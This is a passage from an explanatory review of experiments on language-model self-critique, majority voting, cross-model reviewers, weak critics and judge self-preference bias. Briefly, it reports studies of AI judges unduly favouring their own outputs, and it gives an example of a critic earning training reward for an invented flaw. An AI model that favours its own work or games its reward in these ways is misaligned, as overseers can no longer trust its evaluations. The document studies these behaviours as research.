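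Majority voting made much better use of the same number of model calls than self-critique did. One round of self-critique takes three calls, and it lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the word problems by 0.8 percentage points. A majority vote over three separate answers raised the accuracy of a slightly older version of the model from 76.7 to 82.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues used voting as a baseline for debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. With nine responses, debate reached 83.0 per cent and voting reached 88.2 per cent. Voting needs no answer key, but it requires short answers that a program can compare, so it is harder to apply to essays or software.

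Huang and colleagues also found a simpler explanation for one of Self-Refine's gains. In the task with 20 to 30 given words, the first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use all of them, and only the feedback made this requirement clear. When they reran the experiment on ChatGPT, coverage of the given words rose from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent over seven calls. Adding one sentence to the first prompt, asking for all the words, raised coverage to 81.8 per cent in a single call. Applying Self-Refine's loop to these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1 per cent.

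### Puzzles with a perfect checker

Word problems and questions of everyday knowledge may be poor tests of self-critique, since checking an answer is not obviously easier than finding it. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) used puzzles whose answers are easier to check than to find. In graph colouring, for example, a solver must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Finding a colouring can take a long search, but checking one only requires looking at each link. The other puzzles were the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24, and planning problems about stacking blocks. Short programs can check answers to all of these, so the experiments needed no human labels.

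GPT-4 proposed a solution, then verified and criticised it in a separate query. If it judged the solution correct, the loop stopped. Otherwise the next prompt included every earlier attempt and critique, for up to 15 rounds. Self-critique lowered performance in almost all the domains, and more rounds lowered it further. GPT-4 rejected so many of its own valid solutions that it lost more correct answers than it gained.

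Stechly and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a sound checker, a program that is always right, and performance rose substantially. Next they reduced the checker's feedback from a detailed account of the errors to a bare statement that the answer was wrong, which often made little difference. Finally, they sent GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly, with no record of past attempts, until the checker accepted an answer, and this kept most of the gain.

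Repeated attempts work well when a checker can recognise a right answer. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of being right, 15 attempts will include a right answer 79 per cent of the time. A detailed critique can help more where repetition has already failed, as in the Critique-GRPO experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which used only questions that the model had got wrong four times in a row. For the puzzles, the most valuable part of the loop was deciding reliably when to stop, which GPT-4 could not do.

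Stechly and colleagues expected this result. They think language models mostly retrieve approximate matches to text they have seen. If so, checking a colouring should not be easier for a model than finding one just because it takes less computation. Their experiments show that GPT-4 checked colourings badly, but do not establish why.

### What a fair test requires

The survey by Kamoi and colleagues turned objections like these into conditions, which depend on what a researcher wants to claim:

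- **The model can correct itself unaided.** The same model must write the first answer and the revision, with the same information, and the first answer must be the best that good prompting can get.
- **Outside information helps the model correct itself.** The researcher must also use that information to improve the first answer wherever possible. A code interpreter is exempt, because it needs a program to run.
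- **Self-correction beats other methods.** The comparison must include strong alternatives, such as majority voting, at a comparable computing cost.

A self-critique loop that consults the correct answers cannot support any of these claims. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend scoring the feedback directly, for instance by how accurately it detects errors.

A review of papers published mainly up to May 2024 found no major study in which prompted self-critique had worked on general tasks in a fair test. Self-Refine's test was unfair because some of its prompts for the first answer contained instructions or examples that did not fit the task, including examples with wrong labels. Several experiments on removing harmful content had a similar flaw, in that the first prompt did not ask for a harmless answer, so revision could improve the answer simply by adding that request.

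The conditions also apply to negative results. Kamoi and colleagues argue that anyone who reports a failure must have tried a strong critique prompt. They point out that most studies, including Huang and colleagues', used simple prompts. Better ones might have changed some of the results.

They did accept that self-critique works on certain tasks. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question, which is easier than judging the whole list. It can also check whether a text contains five required words by looking for each one.

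### The first reasoning models

In early 2025, Tang, Li and colleagues (*RealCritic*) compared self-critique by o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, with self-critique by conventional models including Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large. They used five sets of mathematics problems and three multiple-choice tests, all with known answers.

Tang and colleagues score a critique by whether the model's corrected answer is right. They had found that scoring only the critique's verdict was unreliable. When people rated critiques from an earlier test, CriticBench, 81 per cent had the right verdict, but about a third of those were poor.

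Of the models compared, only o1-mini became more accurate by criticising its own answers. The conventional models did not improve, and some became less accurate. For these models, there is little need to compare self-critique with other methods at equal computing cost, because keeping the first answer would have been at least as accurate.

o1-mini's gain may not come from its critiques. A model told to criticise and correct a solution may simply solve the problem again, and its second solution may be better for unrelated reasons. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompts and checked the outputs to limit this, but a model could still do some fresh solving instead of criticising. o1-mini also belongs to the o1 family, which Kamoi and colleagues describe as trained by reinforcement learning to recognise its own mistakes. Its gain is therefore as much evidence about models trained to correct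 themselves as about prompting.

### Checking satisfiability

The most detailed of the newer experiments, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), looked for tasks where self-critique should work. It tested intrinsic self-correction, using answer keys and game scores only to measure the results.

One task was satisfiability (SAT), in which the model receives a logical formula and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. A clause holds if at least one of its parts is true. A typical formula in the study had 19 variables and 40 clauses. As with graph colouring, a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. The second prompt was an instruction to check the clauses one by one and correct the assignment if any failed.

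Accuracy on the 234 formulas rose for every model, and each gain was statistically significant. The last column below, which is not from the study, shows what a model would score if it made two independent attempts and a program picked a valid one.

| Model | First answer | After self-correction | Two attempts and a checking program (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 57.3% |
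| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 99.9% |

The calculated scores are somewhat too high, because some formulas are harder than others and a model that fails one is more likely to fail it again. They still suggest that a second attempt and a few lines of code could have produced much of the gain. The exception is Mistral Large, which gained more from revision than it would have from two independent attempts. Stav and colleagues did not test any method based on extra samples, so their results cannot show how much of the gain such a method would have produced.

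The experiment does show that these models can check this kind of answer. They changed a correct assignment to an incorrect one on at most 2.1 per cent of the formulas, whereas GPT-4 had rejected valid solutions often enough to ruin the loop. The tasks and prompts differ, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the newer models. But the result is evidence against the view that ease of checking makes no difference to a language model.

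### Harder reasoning and expert questions

Stav and colleagues also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning problem, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. On both, the model wrote a separate critique before revising its answer.

On BBEH questions that required a written answer, all five models improved significantly. The gains ranged from 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which started at 80.9 per cent, to 11.7 for DeepSeek, which started at 35.3. On the multiple-choice questions, Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 got slightly worse, and only DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite improved significantly.

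The BBEH gains are hard to interpret because the prompts differed. The first prompt instructed the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", or its multiple-choice equivalent, and to answer in a fixed format. The revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompt added no new facts or constraints, but permission to reason can raise accuracy by itself. A fair test would have given the same permission in the first prompt.

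The first prompt for HLE did ask for step-by-step reasoning, so that objection does not apply. On 200 multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek's score rose from 13.5 to 20.0 per cent and Gemini Flash Lite's from 16.5 to 23.5. The other three models gained 1 to 3 points, which was not significant.

Self-critique also turned some right answers into wrong ones. The study reports changes as a share of all questions, which makes these losses look small on HLE, where the models had few right answers to lose. The table below instead gives corrections as a share of wrong first answers and losses as a share of right ones.

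| Model | SAT: repaired / spoiled | BBEH, written answers: repaired / spoiled | HLE: repaired / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 15% / 24% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 14% / 24% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / under 1% | 22% / 7% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% / under 1% | 24% / 25% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3; 2.5 for HLE) | 100% / 0% | 9% / under 1% | 16% / 27% |

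Claude Haiku 4.5 initially answered 22 of 200 HLE questions correctly. During self-critique, it changed 17 of those answers to wrong ones but corrected 22 of its 178 wrong answers, for a net gain of five. By the break-even formula, a model with these rates would lose accuracy if it initially answered more than about 14 per cent of the questions correctly.

Switching answers at random could produce a similar pattern. A random guess on a question with six options is right 17 per cent of the time. Every model except Gemini Pro started below that level, so switching every answer at random would raise their accuracy on average. The HLE results are therefore poor evidence that the models found their own errors.

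### Does ease of checking predict the gain?

To find out why self-critique helped more on some kinds of BBEH problems than on others, Stav and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to rate each of the 23 kinds. The models rated how easily someone could verify an answer, on a scale from 1 to 100, and how much reasoning the problem required. Their ratings largely agreed.

The average gain across the models rose with the ratings for both verifiability and reasoning. The rank correlation was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 means two lists are in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Object counting, rated 70 for verifiability, gained 10.1 points, while movie recommendation, rated 8, lost 4.3 points. Scores mostly stayed the same or fell on problems that were hard to verify and needed little reasoning.

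The correlation with verifiability leaves a lot unexplained. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, had the largest gain, 16.2 points, but a verifiability of only 36. A bracket-matching task had the highest verifiability, 83, but gained only 3.1 points. The correlation also varied by model, from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The link with reasoning is what one would expect if part of the benefit came from permission to think step by step, which should help most on problems like zebra puzzles.

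### Revising for the sake of it

Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse at a version of the word game Codenames when prompted to review its own clues. The model saw six words and had to give a one-word clue that would lead a guesser to three targets and away from the other three words. The guesser earned a point for each target and lost one for each wrong word. A second prompt then told the model to keep a good clue and replace a risky or weak one. The model replaced 98.7 per cent of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89 points.

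Frequent revision did not always lower scores. Gemini Flash Lite replaced 85 per cent of its clues and improved from 1.20 to 1.29 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 2.1 per cent of its guesses in Hangman, so it did not revise everything it was shown. Clue-giving has no single right answer, so a model told to look for weaknesses in a clue can nearly always find one. Stav and colleagues suggest treating an unusually high revision rate as a warning sign. Developers can measure this rate without labels, but Gemini's result shows that it can also be high when revisions help.

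### When it helps and when it harms

Prompted self-critique is most likely to help when the prompt contains everything needed to check the answer, such as the clauses of a formula, and the model can check one part at a time. It is most likely to harm when the model must rely on the same uncertain knowledge or judgement that produced the answer, especially if most of its first answers are right or the prompt implies that something is wrong. A model that starts with high accuracy can still gain a little, as Gemini 3 Pro did, if it almost never abandons a right answer.

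Even when self-critique helps, it may not be the best use of the extra calls, because simpler methods often suit the same tasks. If the critique would mainly remind the model of a requirement, the developer can put that requirement in the first prompt. If a program can check the answer, the model can try again until an answer passes. If the answers are short and comparable, the developer can take a majority vote. Majority voting did clearly better in the one experiment that matched the number of responses, although that experiment compared it with debate rather than self-critique.

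Self-critique has the fewest competing methods on long outputs with many separate requirements, because no program can judge the whole output and no two drafts are alike enough to vote on. The evidence for self-critique is also thinnest there. The main support comes from Self-Refine's preference tests, which used 2023 models and, in some cases, weak first prompts. Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing, summaries or code. A developer who wants to use self-critique for such work would have to compare revised outputs with fresh attempts from an equally good prompt, and a person would probably have to judge at least a sample of them.

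## Experiments that change who the critic is

In most of the experiments so far, a model criticised an answer it had just written. Giving the answer to another model changes the context, the weights and usually the level of skill together. Even telling the original model that someone else wrote the answer might change its verdict. Developers need to know which change produces the benefit because the costs differ. Labelling the answer as someone else's is free and a fresh session with the same model takes one more call, but a stronger critic can cost more to run than the generator.

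### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* pairs each question with a wrong answer and varies where the wrong answer appears. In one condition, both are in the user's message, and the model replies. In the other, the experimenter writes the wrong answer into the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The tests include 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems in which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error, and 448 problems with errors from real model solutions. Another model scores the results against known answers.

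The blind spot compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. If it recovers from 80 per cent of errors in the user's message but only 20 per cent of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 75 per cent. The average blind spot was 64.5 per cent across 14 open models with no special training in reasoning. Among commercial models, it was 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

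The error is the same in both places, so missing knowledge cannot explain the difference. But authorship is not the only difference between the conditions. A user's message calls for a reply, whereas a reply that already ends with "The answer is 3" looks finished, and no instruction tells the model to check it. The experiment therefore measures whether a model corrects itself without being asked, not whether it can judge its own work when asked.

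The effect of "Wait" supports this reading. Adding that word after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, even though the error was still in the model's own reply. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 4.5 to 79.3 per cent with reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, the model reached 89.4 per cent without any prompt to reconsider, and reasoning models in general had little or no blind spot.

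Authorship, or something close to it, still seems to matter. In two small models, the experimenter measured the average difference between the internal activity an error produced in the user's message and the activity the same error produced in the model's own reply. Shifting a model's activity toward the user-message pattern made it correct more of the errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism. However, an error in the user's message also comes before the start of a new reply, and the design cannot separate the effect of that position from the effect of authorship.

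The 64.5 per cent figure also overstates what a developer would gain by moving a model's answers into a user's message, because the models were able to recognise most of the planted errors. When the test instead used errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them in the user's message. They may have been unable to recognise the rest wherever they appeared.

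### Changing only the label

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of authorship more directly in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They had models choose the better of two answers and added misleading cues, such as a made-up citation in the wrong answer. Each model then checked its own choice for signs of bias and chose again. The critique needed no answer key, though the researchers used one for most of the scoring.

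In a control experiment, the critic, Claude Opus 4.6, was told either that the choice under review was its own or that it came from a different model. The prompt included the choice but not the reasoning behind it, and was otherwise identical in both cases. Each row below covers 500 examples.

| Misleading cue | First judgement | After critique, labelled "own" | After critique, labelled "external" |
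|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| Order of the answers (consistency) | 87.4% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Majority opinion | 95.4% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Positive tone | 86.4% | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| Made-up authority | 78.8% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| Confident wording | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 98.2% | 98.2% |

The label changed the result by at most 0.8 points. Scores for critiques labelled "own" varied by at least as much between this test and the study's main experiment, so there is no sign that the label had any effect.

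Authorship seemed to matter a lot in one experiment and little in the other, most likely because Yin and colleagues asked for a check under both labels. If the blind spot is mainly a failure to start checking, an explicit request should remove most of it, as "Wait" did. Claude Opus 4.6 also ran with its default reasoning, and reasoning models had little blind spot to begin with. Some scores were too close to 100 per cent to reveal a large difference, but not those for made-up authority, where about one judgement in six was still wrong.

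The test covers only one model, and the choice under review was always that model's own, whatever the label said. It can therefore show that Claude was not protecting a choice because of its label, but not that Claude finds its own errors as easily as another model's. The results for made-up authority suggest that Claude does miss some of its own errors. Of 106 choices that Claude first got wrong, the critique led it to correct 28. Typically the critic recognised that the citation was fabricated but still called the judgement unbiased. A warning about the bias before the first judgement fixed 62 of the 106.

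### Bias or inability

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output deserves, is a common reason for distrusting self-critique. It is hard to measure because a judge that wrote the better answer should prefer it. Researchers therefore look at cases where the judge's own answer is worse, according to an answer key or a panel of other models. Choosing that answer is a mistake, but it might not be favouritism, because a judge that could not solve the problem may be fooled by a wrong answer from any model.

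Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. For each question that a judge had got wrong, they found another model that had also failed. They then measured how likely the judge was to prefer each failed answer to the same better one:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own failed answer) − P(judge picks another model's failed answer)

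Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the apparent self-preference remained, so most of what earlier studies had measured was poor judgement in general. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers to competition mathematics problems an average probability of 32.9 per cent, but it gave other models' wrong answers nearly 5 percentage points more.

Despite the average, real bias remains in some cases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own wrong answers by 19.3 points even after the correction, and this preference grew steadily with model size across the family. Asking judges to reason before voting did not reliably reduce the bias. Most models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

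Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied newer models in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* and found large effects on one task. They turned software tests and formatting instructions into yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, so the correct verdicts needed no human labels. They then measured how often a judge wrongly passed an output on criteria that the output had failed. On the software tests, GPT-5 did this about 20 times as often for its own code as for code from unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. On the formatting instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two judges showed a statistically significant bias.

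Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's failures might just be harder to spot because it writes better code. They sorted the programs into difficulty bands by how often 12 judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in each band that contained any of its failures.

This still does not establish favouritism. If a model could recognise why its code would fail, it would probably have written different code, so the bugs left in its work are disproportionately ones it cannot detect. Other models' bugs have not been filtered by what it can detect. A difficulty score averaged over 12 judges cannot identify a bug that is easy for every judge except the model that wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues' control comes closer to ruling out this explanation, because both failed answers are to the same question.

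The remedy depends on why the critic goes wrong. If a model favours text because it recognises the author, hiding the authorship or rewriting the text might help. If it misses an error because it shares the misunderstanding that caused it, only new information or a different critic will help. GPT-5 had a 20-fold ratio even though 97 per cent of its verdicts on the software tests were correct. Its few mistakes fell disproportionately on its own code, which is what a self-critic has to review.

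Switching to another model does not guarantee a neutral critic either. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, paper or film, one by a person and one by a model. All five favoured model-written text in general. On products, they chose GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for human judges. The analysis did not detect an extra preference for a model's own text. It estimated that preference at about 2 points, with an uncertainty interval from −1 to 5, and could have missed one of up to about 4 points. The models tested are also old. Still, if critics share a preference for model-written text, using a second model will not correct for it.

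Pombal and colleagues found that taking a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference on the formatting instructions but did not eliminate it.

### Adding a reviewer from another company

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026, a different author from the Song of *Mind the Gap*) compared reviewers of longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. It then planted 150 errors, five in each, including factual mistakes, contradictions and missing functions. Claude reviewed the work under four conditions, and three models from other companies reviewed it both with and without the original request.

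A program counted an error as found if a reviewer's comment was close enough to it in location and wording. Nobody independently checked the planted errors or the program's matches. The table shows the average results of single reviews. The precision figures are probably all too low, because comments about real flaws that Claude had not planted counted as false alarms.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Recall | Precision |
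|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | Whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude, same conversation, second pass | Whole conversation and first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude, new session | Request and output | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Claude, new session | Output only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Request and output | 38.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Output only | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Output only | 29.3% | 29.2% |
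| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Output only | 23.9% | 34.2% |

A fresh context alone made no clear difference. When Claude saw only the output in a new session, its precision was slightly higher and its recall slightly lower than when it reviewed the work in the original conversation. F1, which combines precision and recall, differed by 1.5 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The new session also hid the original request, so this comparison changed two things at once. When the new session included the request, Claude's F1 was 3.3 points lower than in the original conversation, though Song did not test that difference.

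GPT-5.4 had the highest recall, but its combined score was not significantly higher than Claude's in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model, scored no better than Claude did in its own conversation. A reviewer from another company is therefore not necessarily better.

In the main comparison, each reviewer saw only the output. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7 per cent), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7 per cent). The gain of 14 percentage points was statistically significant, with an uncertainty interval from 7 to 22 points.

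On the 29 pieces of work for which all the reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference of about 4 percentage points was not significant. GPT-5.4 also found 64 errors in a single review, as many as Claude found in two. Much of the gain may therefore come from adding a reviewer that finds more errors, whether or not that reviewer comes from another company.

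Problems with the records make the result less certain. Song audited all 900 review sessions before the final analysis and excluded 44. Fourteen were failed calls to other models, which the first scoring had counted as reviews with no findings. The other 30 were one complete run of Claude's reviews in the original conversation. In that run, 92 per cent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output. The remaining Claude records also lack the raw output, and Song describes them as unverified.

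Results varied a lot between runs, too. Claude's three runs in new sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Mixed pairs found 45 to 57 per cent of the errors and Claude-only pairs found 30 to 43 per cent, depending on which runs were paired, so the two ranges were only two percentage points apart. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in the first run in English, while the scoring program looked for Korean keywords.

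Song made the same comparison using published results from ReaLMistake, an earlier test in which models look for errors in other models' responses. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus raised recall by 0.5 points, which was not significant. The models and tasks differed too much from those in the main experiment for this to confirm or refute the main result, but it doesn't suggest that the result generalizes.

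### When models make the same mistakes

A second critic adds less when it shares the first model's errors, and shared errors are common. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of benchmark results, as Song reports, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If every question had four options and the models guessed at random among the three wrong ones, they would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

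Shared errors do the most harm when the critic reaches the same wrong answer as the generator, because it will probably approve that answer. If it reaches a different wrong answer, it may still object, which at least shows that something is uncertain. The 60 per cent figure does not carry over to open-ended reviews, because multiple-choice tests leave little room for different mistakes.

Song's experiment measured this more directly in reviews of longer work. When Claude reviewed the work twice in new sessions, an average of 52 per cent of the planted errors found by at least one review were found by both. For a Claude review paired with a GPT-5.4 review, the figure was 46 per cent. In the main comparison, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 57 per cent of the errors; they would have found 64 per cent if their misses had been independent. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the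 total to only 58 per cent.

Different models also raise different false alarms. Song used keywords, without a manual check, to class 9.4 per cent of the other models' false alarms as caused by gaps in those models' knowledge. Most of these were claims that a tool or feature mentioned in Claude's work did not exist.

### Critics weaker than the generator

If a weaker critic improves a stronger generator, the improvement cannot come from the critic being more capable. Such a critic would also matter for supervision, because people may one day have to oversee models that are better than them at the task. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a supervisor who cannot solve a problem may still be able to point out a missing condition or an unchecked case.

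The first test involved no training. The strong model answered, a smaller model from the same family criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. For science questions and instruction-following, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) criticised Phi-4 (14 billion). For competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B.

| Test | One attempt, no critic | One attempt, weak critic | Right at least once in 16, no critic | Right at least once in 16, weak critic |
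|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The large gains over 16 attempts are less impressive than they look, because a user still has to pick out the right answer. On four-option science questions, random guessing has a 99 per cent chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts, so a critic could raise this score just by making the generator change its answers more often. With a single attempt, the gain was 1.5 points on science and two problems out of 60 on mathematics.

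The improvement in following instructions is too large to dismiss in this way, but its cause is unclear. The main comparison does not include self-critique by the strong model or revision without any critique. The generator might have done just as well if the researchers had told it to read the instructions again.

A further test makes this explanation more plausible. Where possible, Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had previously led the generator to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Even with these critiques, the generator followed the instructions at least once in 16 attempts for 88.0 per cent of prompts, compared with 77.8 per cent without revision. On the science questions, the bad critiques eliminated the entire gain. The critique's content therefore seems to matter for science questions, but most of the benefit on instruction-following may come from trying again.

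Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to give the improved answers without a critic, a process they call critique distillation. The strong model answers each training question eight times, the weak model criticises each answer, and the strong model revises it. They keep a critique only if it is relevant and useful and the revised answer is correct. Training moves the strong model's word-by-word predictions without the critique closer to those it makes when it can see the critique.

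The filter requires the correct answers, even though the weak critic does not. This undercuts the method's purpose, which is to supervise a model where reliable labels are scarce. A developer with an answer key could also train the model directly on its own correct answers, and the reported experiments do not compare the method with this alternative.

On instructions, average accuracy rose from 61.6 to a peak of 68.7 per cent and was still at that level when training ended. On science questions, with only 129 for training and 121 for testing, it rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent halfway through training, then fell to 39.3. Both peaks overstate how well the method would work in use.

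Few experiments compare a small outside critic with the generator's own critique, but Yin and colleagues did so for language models acting as judges. Their outside critic was an eight-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to detect bias. Across three judges and seven kinds of bias, the judge's own critique gave the better result in 20 of 21 cases. However, the self-critique prompt named the bias to look for. With a generic prompt, Claude's self-critique beat the trained critic on four kinds of bias and lost on three.

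Despite these results, a weak model may be a useful critic, because skill at the task is only loosely linked to skill at criticism. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models found errors in step-by-step reasoning about sound recordings. Two strong models had labelled the steps, and people checked samples and settled disagreements. Accuracy at answering questions did not fully predict skill at finding errors, and one model with 3 billion parameters was a better critic than a model from the same family with 7 billion.

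### Fresh context, a different model or a better one

The evidence that fresh context helps by itself is weak. Song found no significant benefit, and moving a model's natural errors into a user's message helped it catch at most about one in ten of them. A reminder to check may have much of the same effect, at least for models that do not already reason before they answer. Fresh context might still help in long conversations, where a critic might inherit many earlier assumptions, but these experiments did not test that.

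Song's counts allow a rough estimate of how much a second reviewer helps by being a different model, apart from being a better one. The errors missed by Claude and GPT-5.4 had a correlation of about 0.31. For two Claude reviews, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.49, depending on which of the weaker runs was in the pair. If the second reviewer had found as many errors as GPT-5.4 but overlapped with the first as much as another Claude review did, the pair would have found between 52 and 56 per cent of the errors. On this estimate, 10 to 13 points of the 14-point gain came from the second reviewer being more thorough, and 1 to 4 from its missing different errors. These figures come from a single set of runs, but they are consistent with the mixed pair's small gain over two GPT-5.4 reviews.

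The tutorial results are the best sign that having a different model as reviewer helps in itself. Each of the six conditions with an outside reviewer had a higher combined score on tutorials than any of the four with Claude, even with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer overall. On code the order reversed, and Claude in a new session did best. With only ten pieces of each type and no significance test, this could be chance. It could also mean that Claude is better at reviewing code in general, whoever wrote it.

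An experiment could separate these explanations by having two models of similar strength produce the same kinds of work, then review both their own work and each other's. If using a different model helps in itself, each model should find a larger share of the other's errors than the other finds when reviewing its own work. The experiment in Song used only Claude's work, so it cannot show whether a reviewer is good at finding errors in general or just Claude's errors.

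## Experiments that train a separate critic

In most of the experiments so far, the critic was a general-purpose model following a prompt, but developers can also train a model specifically to criticise. CriticGPT's training relied on contractors. Newer methods avoid most of that human work by rewarding critiques automatically in reinforcement learning, but the developer still has to decide which critiques to reward.

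### What to reward

Training can reward a critic for a correct verdict, a critique that a judge rates highly, or a better revision by the generator. All three rewards can mislead, even on a simple word problem. Suppose Mia buys four pens at $3 each and pays with a $20 note. The generator correctly calculates the total as $12, but calculates her change as $7 instead of $8.

| Critique | Right verdict? | Reads well? | Right revision? |
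|---|---|---|---|
| "The pens cost $15, not $12. Incorrect." | Yes | Yes, unless the judge checks the price | Yes, if the generator ignores the claim and redoes the subtraction |
| "The steps are clear, but the answer should explain that the $7 is Mia's change. Correct." | No | Yes | No |
| "20 − 12 is 8, not 7. Incorrect." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The critique about the price invents a flaw, yet it can earn any of the rewards.

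A verdict has only two possible values, so a critic can often get it right without finding the real flaw. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens when models choose the better of two responses. In one example, a model comparing two explanations of the French Revolution chose the better one for its structure and called both accurate, although the worse one contained historical errors. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the models' critiques with human ones. By this measure, the critique was flawed in 26 per cent of Gemini's own correct choices, 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model's. These figures may be too high, because a critique can be valid without making the same points as a person's.

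Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its explanations worse, as examples in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) illustrate. Wang and colleagues gave judges a bonus when they chose correctly and their critique made the same main points as a human's. This produced more accurate judges than rewarding the choice alone. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained a model to predict the bonus for examples without them.

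A critique that a judge rates highly can also be of little use to the generator. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, by Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026; a different Kim from the one who studied correlated errors), Qwen3-8B revised its writing using critiques from either an 8-billion or a 32-billion-parameter model. On a ten-point scale, the larger model's critiques scored 0.13 points higher with a judge but 0.22 points lower on how closely Qwen3-8B followed them. For a martial-arts story, the smaller critic suggested local changes, such as adding a rival, and the generator made most of them. The larger critic suggested a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending, and the generator adopted only fragments. On average, though, the larger critic's feedback led to revisions that were 0.09 points better.

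If a critic's reward is based on the revised answer, it depends on the result whether or not the critique caused it. A capable generator may fix its answer without using the critique, and a valid critique may go unrewarded because the generator cannot act on it.

### A critic for code

The revision reward is easiest to use for code, because tests can show whether a revised program works. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it in a method called CTRL. The critic and the generator both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and only the critic was trained. Each critique contained an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and the critic was prompted not to give the solution. Training used 18,820 programming problems with tests, but no human critiques.

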